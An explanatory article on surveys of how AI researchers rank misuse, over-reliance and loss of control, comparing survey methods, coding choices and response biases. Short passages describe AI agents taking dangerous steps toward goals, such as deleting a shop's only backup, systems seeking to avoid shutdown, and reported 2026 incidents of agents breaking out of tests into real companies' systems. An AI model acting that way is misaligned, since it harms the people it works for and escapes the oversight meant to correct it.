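# How AI researchers and practitioners rank misuse, over-reliance and the risk of systems that outperform people

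## The three risks and the people who rank them

For about ten years, survey teams have asked people who study, build or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) which of its dangers matter most. Respondents name dozens, from job losses to the energy that data centres use. Much of the argument about priorities concerns three: that people will misuse AI systems, that people will depend on them too heavily, and that engineers will build systems that outperform people and that nobody can control.

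Two surveys published in 2026 appear to disagree about how seriously researchers take a loss of control. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had published AI papers what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed the field since 2016, asked how likely such an outcome was. The median answer was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Both teams collected their answers in 2024, about half a year apart, so timing probably explains little of the gap.

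Both results can be true, because the 3% is a share of people and the 10% is a median estimate. If a hundred researchers each saw a 10% chance that AI ends in human extinction, ninety-seven of them might still name fraud, false news or unemployment as their greatest worry, since those harms are already here. Similarly, Portfolio reports that more respondents to the AI Impacts survey were seriously concerned about the spread of false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

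Some tension remains, because someone who sincerely sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction might be expected to rank it first, and most researchers do not. They may think the danger is distant or beyond their power to affect, or they may have given a number without much conviction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubted most respondents to such surveys perform a careful risk analysis.

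### Worry, likelihood, severity and urgency

When people are asked what worries them most, their answers mix how bad an outcome would be, how likely it seems and whether anybody is dealing with it, so the greatest worry may not be the likeliest outcome. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the reporters say they ask nearly every AI leader they meet this question, and almost all name an engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. The reporters themselves call this plausible but not likely.

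Respondents need a defined event and period to estimate likelihood, and both vary considerably between surveys. AI Impacts asks about extinction or a comparable loss of power, and its methods *FAQ* compares answers with and without a hundred-year limit. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland convened a panel of 272 specialists, who estimated the chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of such harm. A 10% estimate for harm of that size concerns a far smaller event than a 10% estimate for extinction.

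People tend to leave out the definitions when they cite a number in public debate. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, gave the AI Impacts median as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

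Severity is the amount of harm that follows if something goes wrong. The 272 specialists' severity scores also reflect likelihood, because they spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains. Even with likelihood included, the scores ranked the risks differently from the specialists' top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led among those concerns, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports, while dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities in an AI system that could enable mass harm, led on severity. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the specialists also thought that over-reliance, false information and fraud could reshape business and society without any catastrophe.

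Urgency concerns what to act on first, and it depends on timing and on whether delay would close off a remedy. A person can consider extinction the worst outcome and still put fraud first, because victims are losing money today. Another can think extinction improbable and still want immediate work on it, because nobody could repair it afterwards. The organisers of a book talk at Harvard asked about priority and probability separately. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 93% of 89 attendees agreed before the talk that reducing AI existential risk should be a global priority, although their median estimate of the risk was 50%. Many of those who agreed, in other words, thought the outcome no more likely than not. (The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5%.)

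### What the three risks are

Misuse is the use of an AI system or its output to do harm, or for a purpose it is unfit for. Using a program to imitate a pensioner's grandson on the phone and swindle the pensioner is malicious use. Letting a chatbot meant for drafting letters decide which job applicants to reject is inappropriate use, though the manager responsible may have good intentions. Researchers often don't distinguish between the two. Karanam sorted most of the answers that O'Donovan's team at University College London received, and reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents frequently mentioned misuse but seldom described a specific case, so it was unclear whether they meant intentional harm.

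Over-reliance means depending on an AI system more than its reliability warrants. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app past warning signs and down a closed road. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice when it is wrong or miss what it fails to flag. Over the years, the same driver may lose the ability to cross town without the app, a loss known as deskilling. Dependence can also be emotional, as when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening and stops calling friends.

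Survey teams categorize these risks differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative puts misplaced trust, dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI into one category, "overreliance and unsafe use", and the delegation of key decisions into another. O'Donovan and colleagues counted overuse, uncritical use and deskilling separately. A risk that a team splits across several categories will rank lower than one it keeps in a single category.

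The fear about systems that outperform people concerns those with broad abilities and access to the outside world, whose goals differ from what their makers intended. Outperforming people is not dangerous by itself, as chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without harming anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that people set a goal for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach it. On a small scale, an agent told to cut a shop's storage costs might delete the only backup of the accounts, but the shopkeeper can still switch it off. Loss of control begins when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, and existential risk is the extreme case.

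The three risks overlap. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, fears systems that could design viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Human attackers misusing an obedient AI would choose the same weapons. Over-reliance can also gradually become loss of control. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a non-profit working on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people hand over more and more power as AI automates more of the economy.

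Suppose a caller uses a clone of the finance director's voice to ask an accounts clerk for an urgent transfer, and the clerk makes it. The caller's act is malicious use. The clerk, who could have rung the director back, trusted a machine's output more than it deserved, though without knowing that a machine had produced it. If the firm had left payments to an AI agent that no employee could halt, a failure of control would have made things worse. O'Donovan and colleagues filed one respondent's answer about deepfakes and voice imitation under fraud. Another respondent describing the same scene might have complained of blind trust in AI or missing human oversight, for which the team had separate categories.

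### The people who answer

Researchers who publish AI papers are the easiest group to reach, since their papers list their addresses. They know how current methods work and where they fail, but this gives them no special skill in forecasting and little knowledge of how criminals or hospital managers behave. Most are academics whose grants and reputations depend on the field's standing. In the University College London sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an idea from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, and they believe their results support it. However, they measured how much opinions varied between respondents, which is not quite the same as how uncertain each respondent was.

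AI-risk specialists study harms for a living and can compare dangers that a machine-learning researcher may never have considered. The panel of 272 included risk staff from banks, members of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. Specialists' work matters more if the risks are large, and whoever chooses the participants can influence the results. Organisers conducted the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* at an event about existential risk. A commenter on its web page objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment", and the person who replied accepted this as fair, given the event's subject.

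Forecasters have track records that others can check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys on AI, recruits subject experts and "superforecasters", who qualified through their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Forecasters work best with events that can be checked by a set date. For example, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters have their accuracy records at stake, but this gives them little incentive to be accurate about extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast.

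Practitioners build, deploy, secure or oversee AI systems for a living. Security and deployment staff see attacks and failed installations that researchers may read about much later or never. But they mostly see those in one sector, and their budgets and missions depend on the threats they report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national-security practitioners. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the project, so the sponsor also had a stake in the findings.

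Employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, can examine those models before outsiders can, but they are hard to survey. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few of their employees. Their pay depends on the companies' success, which could lead them to play down danger, or to exaggerate it as proof of how powerful the product is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, insisted that such fears were not a marketing stunt. His resignation makes that claim somewhat more credible, but his views may not be typical of his former colleagues.

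### The open letters of 2023 and the surveys that followed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Work on the pace of AI development still cites the letter, including *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A signature revealed little about a person's reasons, so *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked signatories separately whether a moratorium was necessary, whether it would happen, and whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than maliciously applied AI.

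In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, IBTimes Australia reports. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. The statement doesn't specify how likely extinction is or how it would happen, so a researcher who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign.

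Critics replied that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights. TVW was still reporting a version of this complaint in late 2026. Neither letter could show what the wider field believed, because only people who agreed with it signed.

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016 and 2022, and again in autumn 2023, when it widened its list of venues and reached 2,778 researchers. Its critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. Katja Grace, who leads the research, answered that at least one survey should find out whether researchers share the concern. In 2024, O'Donovan's team set out to test whether the public debate represented researchers' opinions. The team also had a position, and its paper faults AI safety research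 for favouring long-term, speculative risks over immediate ones. Smaller polls followed, the latest by the publication Cybernews. The Romanian site Playtech reported that poll in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Survey | Respondents | Answers collected | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Autumn 2023 | Dates of AI milestones, probability of extreme outcomes |
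| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | Greatest worry in the respondent's own words, attitudes to risks and benefits |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | 1,580 authors of AI papers | December 2024 | Dates of AI milestones, probability of extreme outcomes |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 272 specialists | Late 2025 | Severity of 24 risks, top three concerns |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national-security practitioners | Project began October 2025 | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI |
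| Cybernews | 103 authors of AI papers | 1–9 October 2026 | Timing of advanced AI, main dangers, pace of development |

Only the Cybernews poll, the smallest of these surveys, came after the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national-security survey, says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that those incidents all happened after her survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. The 3% and 10% figures describe opinion in 2024, though people were still quoting them against each other in autumn 2026.

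## What AI researchers name as their main worry

The 3% figure comes from one question that O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories, or codes. The ranking depends heavily on how the team defined those codes.

### How the team ran the survey

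O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a public website where scientists share their work, often before peer review. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Of the people invited, 5.3% finished the survey and 3.7% (3,718 people) answered the question about their greatest worry.

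With that many answers, chance alone would shift the share who named existential risk by little more than half a percentage point either way. Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't, could shift it much further, and its direction is hard to guess. Researchers who often think about AI's effects on society are probably more likely to accept such an invitation, but they might fear extinction or might consider the whole subject a distraction. The authors accept that respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

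The team published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Karanam released the coded answers later that year, and the full paper followed in March 2026, about twenty months after the answers were collected. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

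Karanam first tried automated methods, then read the answers and sorted them by hand. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so an answer such as "criminals will fake videos of politicians" could count as both malicious use and misinformation. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and another reader would surely have drawn some of them differently.

### What researchers answered

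Malicious use was the most common main worry, named in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth of fifty codes, at 3.4%.

Some of the answers would probably not have appeared on a list written in advance. About 5% of respondents worried most about hype, and a similar share about the public's poor understanding of AI. Another 1% worried most that progress would stall, and 1.4% weren't worried at all, including one who wrote that AI is "just a software". The main strength of letting respondents answer in their own words is that researchers don't need to guess the possible answers, and they don't suggest dangers that respondents wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

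Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues think these answers reflect a familiar view that the technology and its makers are neutral and that problems start with users. However, two thirds of respondents to the same survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects.

The main weakness of free-text answers is that they are very short. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its sample answer describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malice. It defined malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, but the respondent in that sample answer also blames armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, and adds that a rogue superintelligence is no worry at all. A coder has to assign such answers to a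 code, and with the top two codes less than a point apart, a few dozen decisions could have reversed their order.

### How the categories change the ranking

Over-reliance was not the only risk that the team split. It had one code for existential risk and another for problems of alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems pursue what people want and stay under their direction. Adding up the codes that belong to each of the three risks gives a rather different picture from the published list:

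| Risk | Codes and their share of answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use 10.6%, misuse 9.9% | 20.5% |
| Over-reliance | Overuse 3.3%, uncritical use 3.0%, deskilling 2.3%, missing human oversight 1.9% | 10.5% |
| Loss of control | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4%, advanced AI 2.0%, disempowerment 1.0% | 10.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues did not group the codes this way or publish these totals. The sums are upper bounds, because an answer with two codes from the same row counts twice. For example, an answer saying that a misaligned AI will wipe out humanity might appear under both alignment and existential risk. The true figure for each row lies between its largest single code and its sum, which is 3.3% to 10.5% for over-reliance and 4.0% to 10.4% for loss of control.

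The true figures are probably nearer the top of those ranges. The team reports overlap only for the four codes about use, and it is small. Those codes' shares sum to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers received at least one of them. If the codes in the table overlap to a similar degree, roughly a tenth of respondents named over-reliance and roughly a tenth named loss of control, which is too close to rank one above the other.

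Misuse ranks first regardless of overlap, because its minimum of 10.6% is just above the maximum for either of the other risks. But this depends on counting both kinds of misuse as one risk. "Incorrect or inappropriate use" is close to the blind trust that the team coded as uncritical use. If most people who wrote "misuse" were thinking of cases like a doctor letting a chatbot choose the treatment, their 9.9% would belong with over-reliance. Over-reliance could then reach 20.4%, against 10.6% for malicious use. Most of the answers are too vague to settle this. Misuse may also rank higher because the word is so convenient. A respondent in a hurry can use it to cover almost any bad outcome, while people describe over-reliance in many different ways, and each description tends to get its own code.

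The row for loss of control is also debatable. The sample answer under advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which hardly expresses a fear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches or outperforms people at most tasks.) Disempowerment includes the loss of meaning in life when machines do the work, which could happen even if people kept full control of the machines. But the table also leaves out the 1.6% of answers coded as safety, where the sample answer is a warning that AGI is approaching and people are not ready.

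Grouping related answers would raise the totals for other causes too. Power concentration, inequality, profit motives and the conduct of technology companies add up to 13.0%, more than either over-reliance or loss of control. The regrouping therefore doesn't make loss of control the field's second-greatest worry. But the "only 3%" figure covers a fairly narrow set of answers, those that Karanam read as a fear of catastrophe or extinction. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

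### Who worries about what

The clearest divide was over AGI. About half of respondents (51%) agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team did not define the term and people may have had different systems in mind. Even among believers, only 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of non-believers. Hype was the main worry of 2% of believers and 10% of non-believers. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who think AGI will never arrive have little reason to fear it and good reason to be irritated by those who promise it.

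Believers included more people who fear extinction, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Different people may hold these two views, though some believers may accept the risk because they expect very large benefits.

Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Researchers in firms named hype more often than those in universities (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), and almost none of them named harm to the environment. The difference on jobs may be due to chance, because comparing fifty codes across several groups will produce a few two-point gaps even where no real difference exists. The gap on hype between believers and non-believers is far too large to be due to chance.

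According to Karanam, the 3% figure for existential risk, by contrast, was much the same in industry and academia. If AI companies do exaggerate the danger to sell their products, the exaggeration had not noticeably affected what company researchers said in an academic survey. This is weak evidence, because the sample included many firms besides the few that build the most capable models.

### The same researchers with a list in front of them

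The survey also included questions that pollsters had already put to the British public. One came from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which asked adults in Great Britain between July and October 2023 how AI could have a negative impact on their lives. People could choose as many answers as they liked. The table compares the replies with the nearest codes from the free-text question.

| Worry | British public, from a list | Researchers, from a list | Researchers, in their own words |
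|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 68% | 77% | 8.8% (misinformation) |
| Personal data used without consent | 72% | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 60% | 59% | 0.9% (fraud), 1.2% (security) |

Researchers and the public chose these worries at similar rates, although O'Donovan and colleagues had expected marked differences. The two groups differed far more on the benefits. According to Tech Brew, 54% of researchers thought AI has more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. ONS found that 14% of the public saw more benefits and 28% saw more risks. Researchers seem to recognise much the same dangers as the public but expect more benefits. The surveys were nearly a year apart, which could explain some of the difference.

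The last two columns come from the same survey of researchers. When the survey listed cybercrime as an option, 59% chose it, but only about 2% of free-text answers concerned fraud or security. The free-text results alone would therefore greatly understate how many researchers care about cybercrime. For the same reason, the 3.4% for existential risk doesn't show how many researchers consider extinction a serious danger, which could be 5% or 50%.

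A question about "one thing" shows what comes to mind first, which matters because people tend to talk about and work on whatever is at the front of their minds. But the answer also depends on recent news and on how easy the worry is to put into words, and it doesn't measure how large a person thinks that risk or any other is. When a survey instead offers a list of risks, a high percentage for one of them may include many people who had never thought about it until they saw it on the screen, because ticking a box takes no effort.

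A survey has to ask for a rating or a probability to measure how large people think a risk is. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust surveys that ask for probabilities, including those by AI Impacts, because they think the figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the AI Impacts team argues that researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses. How severe people rate a risk can differ widely from how often they name it as a top concern. The specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked over-reliance and unsafe use eighth among their top concerns but twentieth out of 24 risks by severity.

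Answers also depend on the setting of the question. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) asked 22 software developers what worried them about using AI in their daily work. From a list, they mostly chose introducing defects, automating their own jobs away, losing their skills, and AI turning out to be a gimmick. By contrast, only 2.3% of the answers to the UCL question concerned deskilling. Twenty-two people can't represent a profession, but the difference makes sense, because people asked about their working day think of their own skills, while people asked about "AI" in general think more readily of what others might do with it.

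### What researchers said in interviews

Unlike a team analysing thousands of typed answers, an interviewer can ask what a person means by "misuse". Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to about 100 AI researchers in February and March 2022, well before ChatGPT's release. Most had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. But few replied, which Gates later said had biased the sample towards friendly people.

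Each interview began with an open question about what excited and worried the researcher most. The worries included unfair algorithms, surveillance, manipulation, military uses, and misuse by companies and governments. Some feared that academics would be pushed out of the field. Gates then presented two arguments for existential risk and asked for a response. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Many agreed, partly because they saw similar problems in existing systems. Fewer accepted the second argument, that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Some replied that designers would not set goals in that way, and others that people could physically stop the machine. Several of them thought misuse was the bigger problem.

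Gates often argued back, so the later answers in each conversation reflect how researchers responded to persuasion as well as what they believed beforehand. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and some researchers said nuclear war and other large-scale dangers were more pressing than AI.

In a talk covering 86 of the interviews, Gates reported that only about 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Unfamiliarity, more than considered judgement, may therefore explain why the risk was absent from their first answers in 2022. This explanation was weaker by 2024, after two widely reported open letters and a year of headlines about extinction. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on later interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, who almost certainly knew the arguments, but people who chose that career are a poor guide to how common the worry is in the wider field.

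For *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for an MIT course and not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the early signatories of the 2023 pause letter, which warned of systems that nobody could control. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews. Most contributors did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter described. They talked about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, bad actors, lost jobs and the concentration of power, much as the UCL respondents did a year later. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the interviewers that he had signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

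## What AI researchers answer to fixed questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times with almost identical questions, is the longest-running source of evidence on how serious AI researchers think the dangers are. It names possible outcomes and asks how much concern they deserve or how likely they are. Respondents express far more concern about misuse than about losing control of AI. In the latest round, however, about half also saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparable loss of power.

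### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year to take its survey. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 the list has also included three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 15% of those recipients replied. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not accept or refuse because of their views on risk. The team also tested a $50 reward on a small random group, which replied much more often than an unpaid group, so the team offered the reward to everybody.

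No respondent sees the whole survey. Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and lets researchers test the wording. If two random groups answer different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording.

Several questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.

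| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | Median chance of extinction or similar loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The fourth round came out in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and Portfolio reported its main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed 472 respondents it had invited by mistake.

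### How much concern eleven scenarios deserve

In 2023, a random group of 1,345 respondents rated whether eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern. The table ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme", but the percentages combine "substantial" and "extreme".

| Scenario | Nearest of the three risks | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
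| AI makes it easy to spread false information | Misuse | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | Misuse | 79% | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | None | 71% | 69–72% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% | 69–72% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | None | Over 30% | – |
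| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Loss of control | Over 30% | 43% or 46% |
| People spend more time with AI and less with one another | Over-reliance | Over 30% | – |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | None | 47% | – |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | Loss of control | Over 30% | 43% or 46% |
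| Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | None | Over 30% | – |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives exact percentages for six scenarios. For each of the others, it reports only that more than 30% of respondents were seriously concerned. For 2024, Portfolio gives 46% and 43% for the two scenarios about badly set goals, but its paraphrase doesn't make clear which percentage belongs to which scenario.

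Four of the five highest-rated scenarios involve misuse. One of the four is ambiguous, because "AI systems manipulate" could describe a government using AI for propaganda or a system pursuing its own aims. Misuse would still rank first if that scenario were counted as loss of control.

The list barely covers over-reliance. No scenario describes people accepting bad advice from a machine or losing their skills, and the closest one is about losing human company. Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 did. So dependence's low rank doesn't show that researchers think it unimportant. One cause of over-reliance is that people who cannot tell why a system recommends something will find it harder to judge when to trust it. On another question in the same survey, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's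 choices.

The AI Impacts team acknowledges that its ratings of concern cannot separate how severe a scenario would be from how likely it is. False information may rank first because nearly everyone expects it, while the catastrophe scenario may rank lower because many people think it unlikely.

In the 2024 answers, fewer than half of respondents thought that either scenario about badly set goals deserved substantial concern, yet 51% gave extinction or permanent loss of power at least a 10% chance. Some may have had other causes in mind, such as an engineered virus or a dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow. Others may expect the catastrophe after the thirty years that the concern question covers. People may also answer different questions inconsistently, and the answers to the probability questions are some evidence of this.

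### How likely an extreme outcome seems

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asks about "future AI advances" in general, the second about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third about the next hundred years. All respondents also divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full wording and the averages.

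| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, from any AI advance | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

In the first two rows, the group that read about loss of control gave higher probabilities of extinction than the group asked about extinction from AI by any route. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those routes and cannot be likelier than all of them together. The same thing happened in 2022, and with groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of three points between the means. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. This framing effect matters for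 comparing risks because it suggests that researchers take loss of control more seriously when somebody mentions it.

The drop to a mean of 9% in the last row also looks odd, because the estimates should, if anything, be higher. An "extremely bad" effect is a broader category than extinction, and the question tells respondents to assume that machines can already outperform people at everything. People seem to give lower estimates for disaster when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes, since raising one means lowering another.

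AI Impacts emphasises that the medians are nearly the same across all versions. This is fair evidence that the typical respondent sees a chance of several per cent, but it doesn't make 5% or 10% a precise measurement.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

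In 2024 the median for the first version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Answers changed less than the doubling suggests. Because people like round numbers, many answer exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other once half of respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, 47% already did. Across all three versions, the share rose from about 46% to 51%, a real but fairly small shift towards pessimism if the two samples are comparable.

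AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments.

### Whether people who say 5% mean 5%

Few people have practice estimating very small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the ordinary question. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the AI Impacts medians would mean very little.

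AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny number. These are good arguments against the idea that people had trouble entering small numbers, but weaker ones against the possibility that the lightning example or a box marked "%" changes what people believe. AI Impacts could test this by showing such examples to a random part of its next sample.

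AI Impacts also points out that people who had thought more about the social effects of very advanced machines gave somewhat higher numbers. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. If reflection exposed 5% as a careless answer, one would expect the opposite. But people who fear AI have more reason to think about it, as the team acknowledges. (The paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. That cannot be right if, as a neighbouring table states, the median for people who had thought more was 5%.)

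### Who answers and who declines

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the results could still have substantial non-response bias. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, though it suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people.

A comparison of 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Respondents from industry, Asia, North America and Europe each gave medians of at least 5% too. Including the people who declined would change the overall median much only if their opinions differed from those of respondents with the same kind of job and background.

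To test whether worried researchers had raised the result by being more likely to answer, AI Impacts looked only at people who said they had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Few people left after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had given the lowest answer, the median would have stayed at 5%.

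These checks make it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the 2023 figure. Only about 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of such machines. That low share is evidence against bias, but together with the median of 16 minutes spent on the whole survey, it also shows that most of the probabilities are quick guesses.

The checks are also less reassuring about the 2024 round, in which the response rate fell to 10%. Part of the rise in the median could come from a change in who answered. AI Impacts, which has criticised O'Donovan's team for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys, left 23% of replies out of its own 2024 analysis. It had a good reason, since those people should not have been invited, but the number of mistaken invitations suggests that the mailing list was less accurate than it should have been.

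### Sponsors and the choice of questions

Critics object to the sponsors of the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Katja Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to pay for this and then introduce bias on purpose.

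This argument depends on trusting her account of her own motives. The openness of the work is better protection against bias. The team registered its plan for the 2023 survey in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so critics who suspect the analysis is slanted can redo it themselves.

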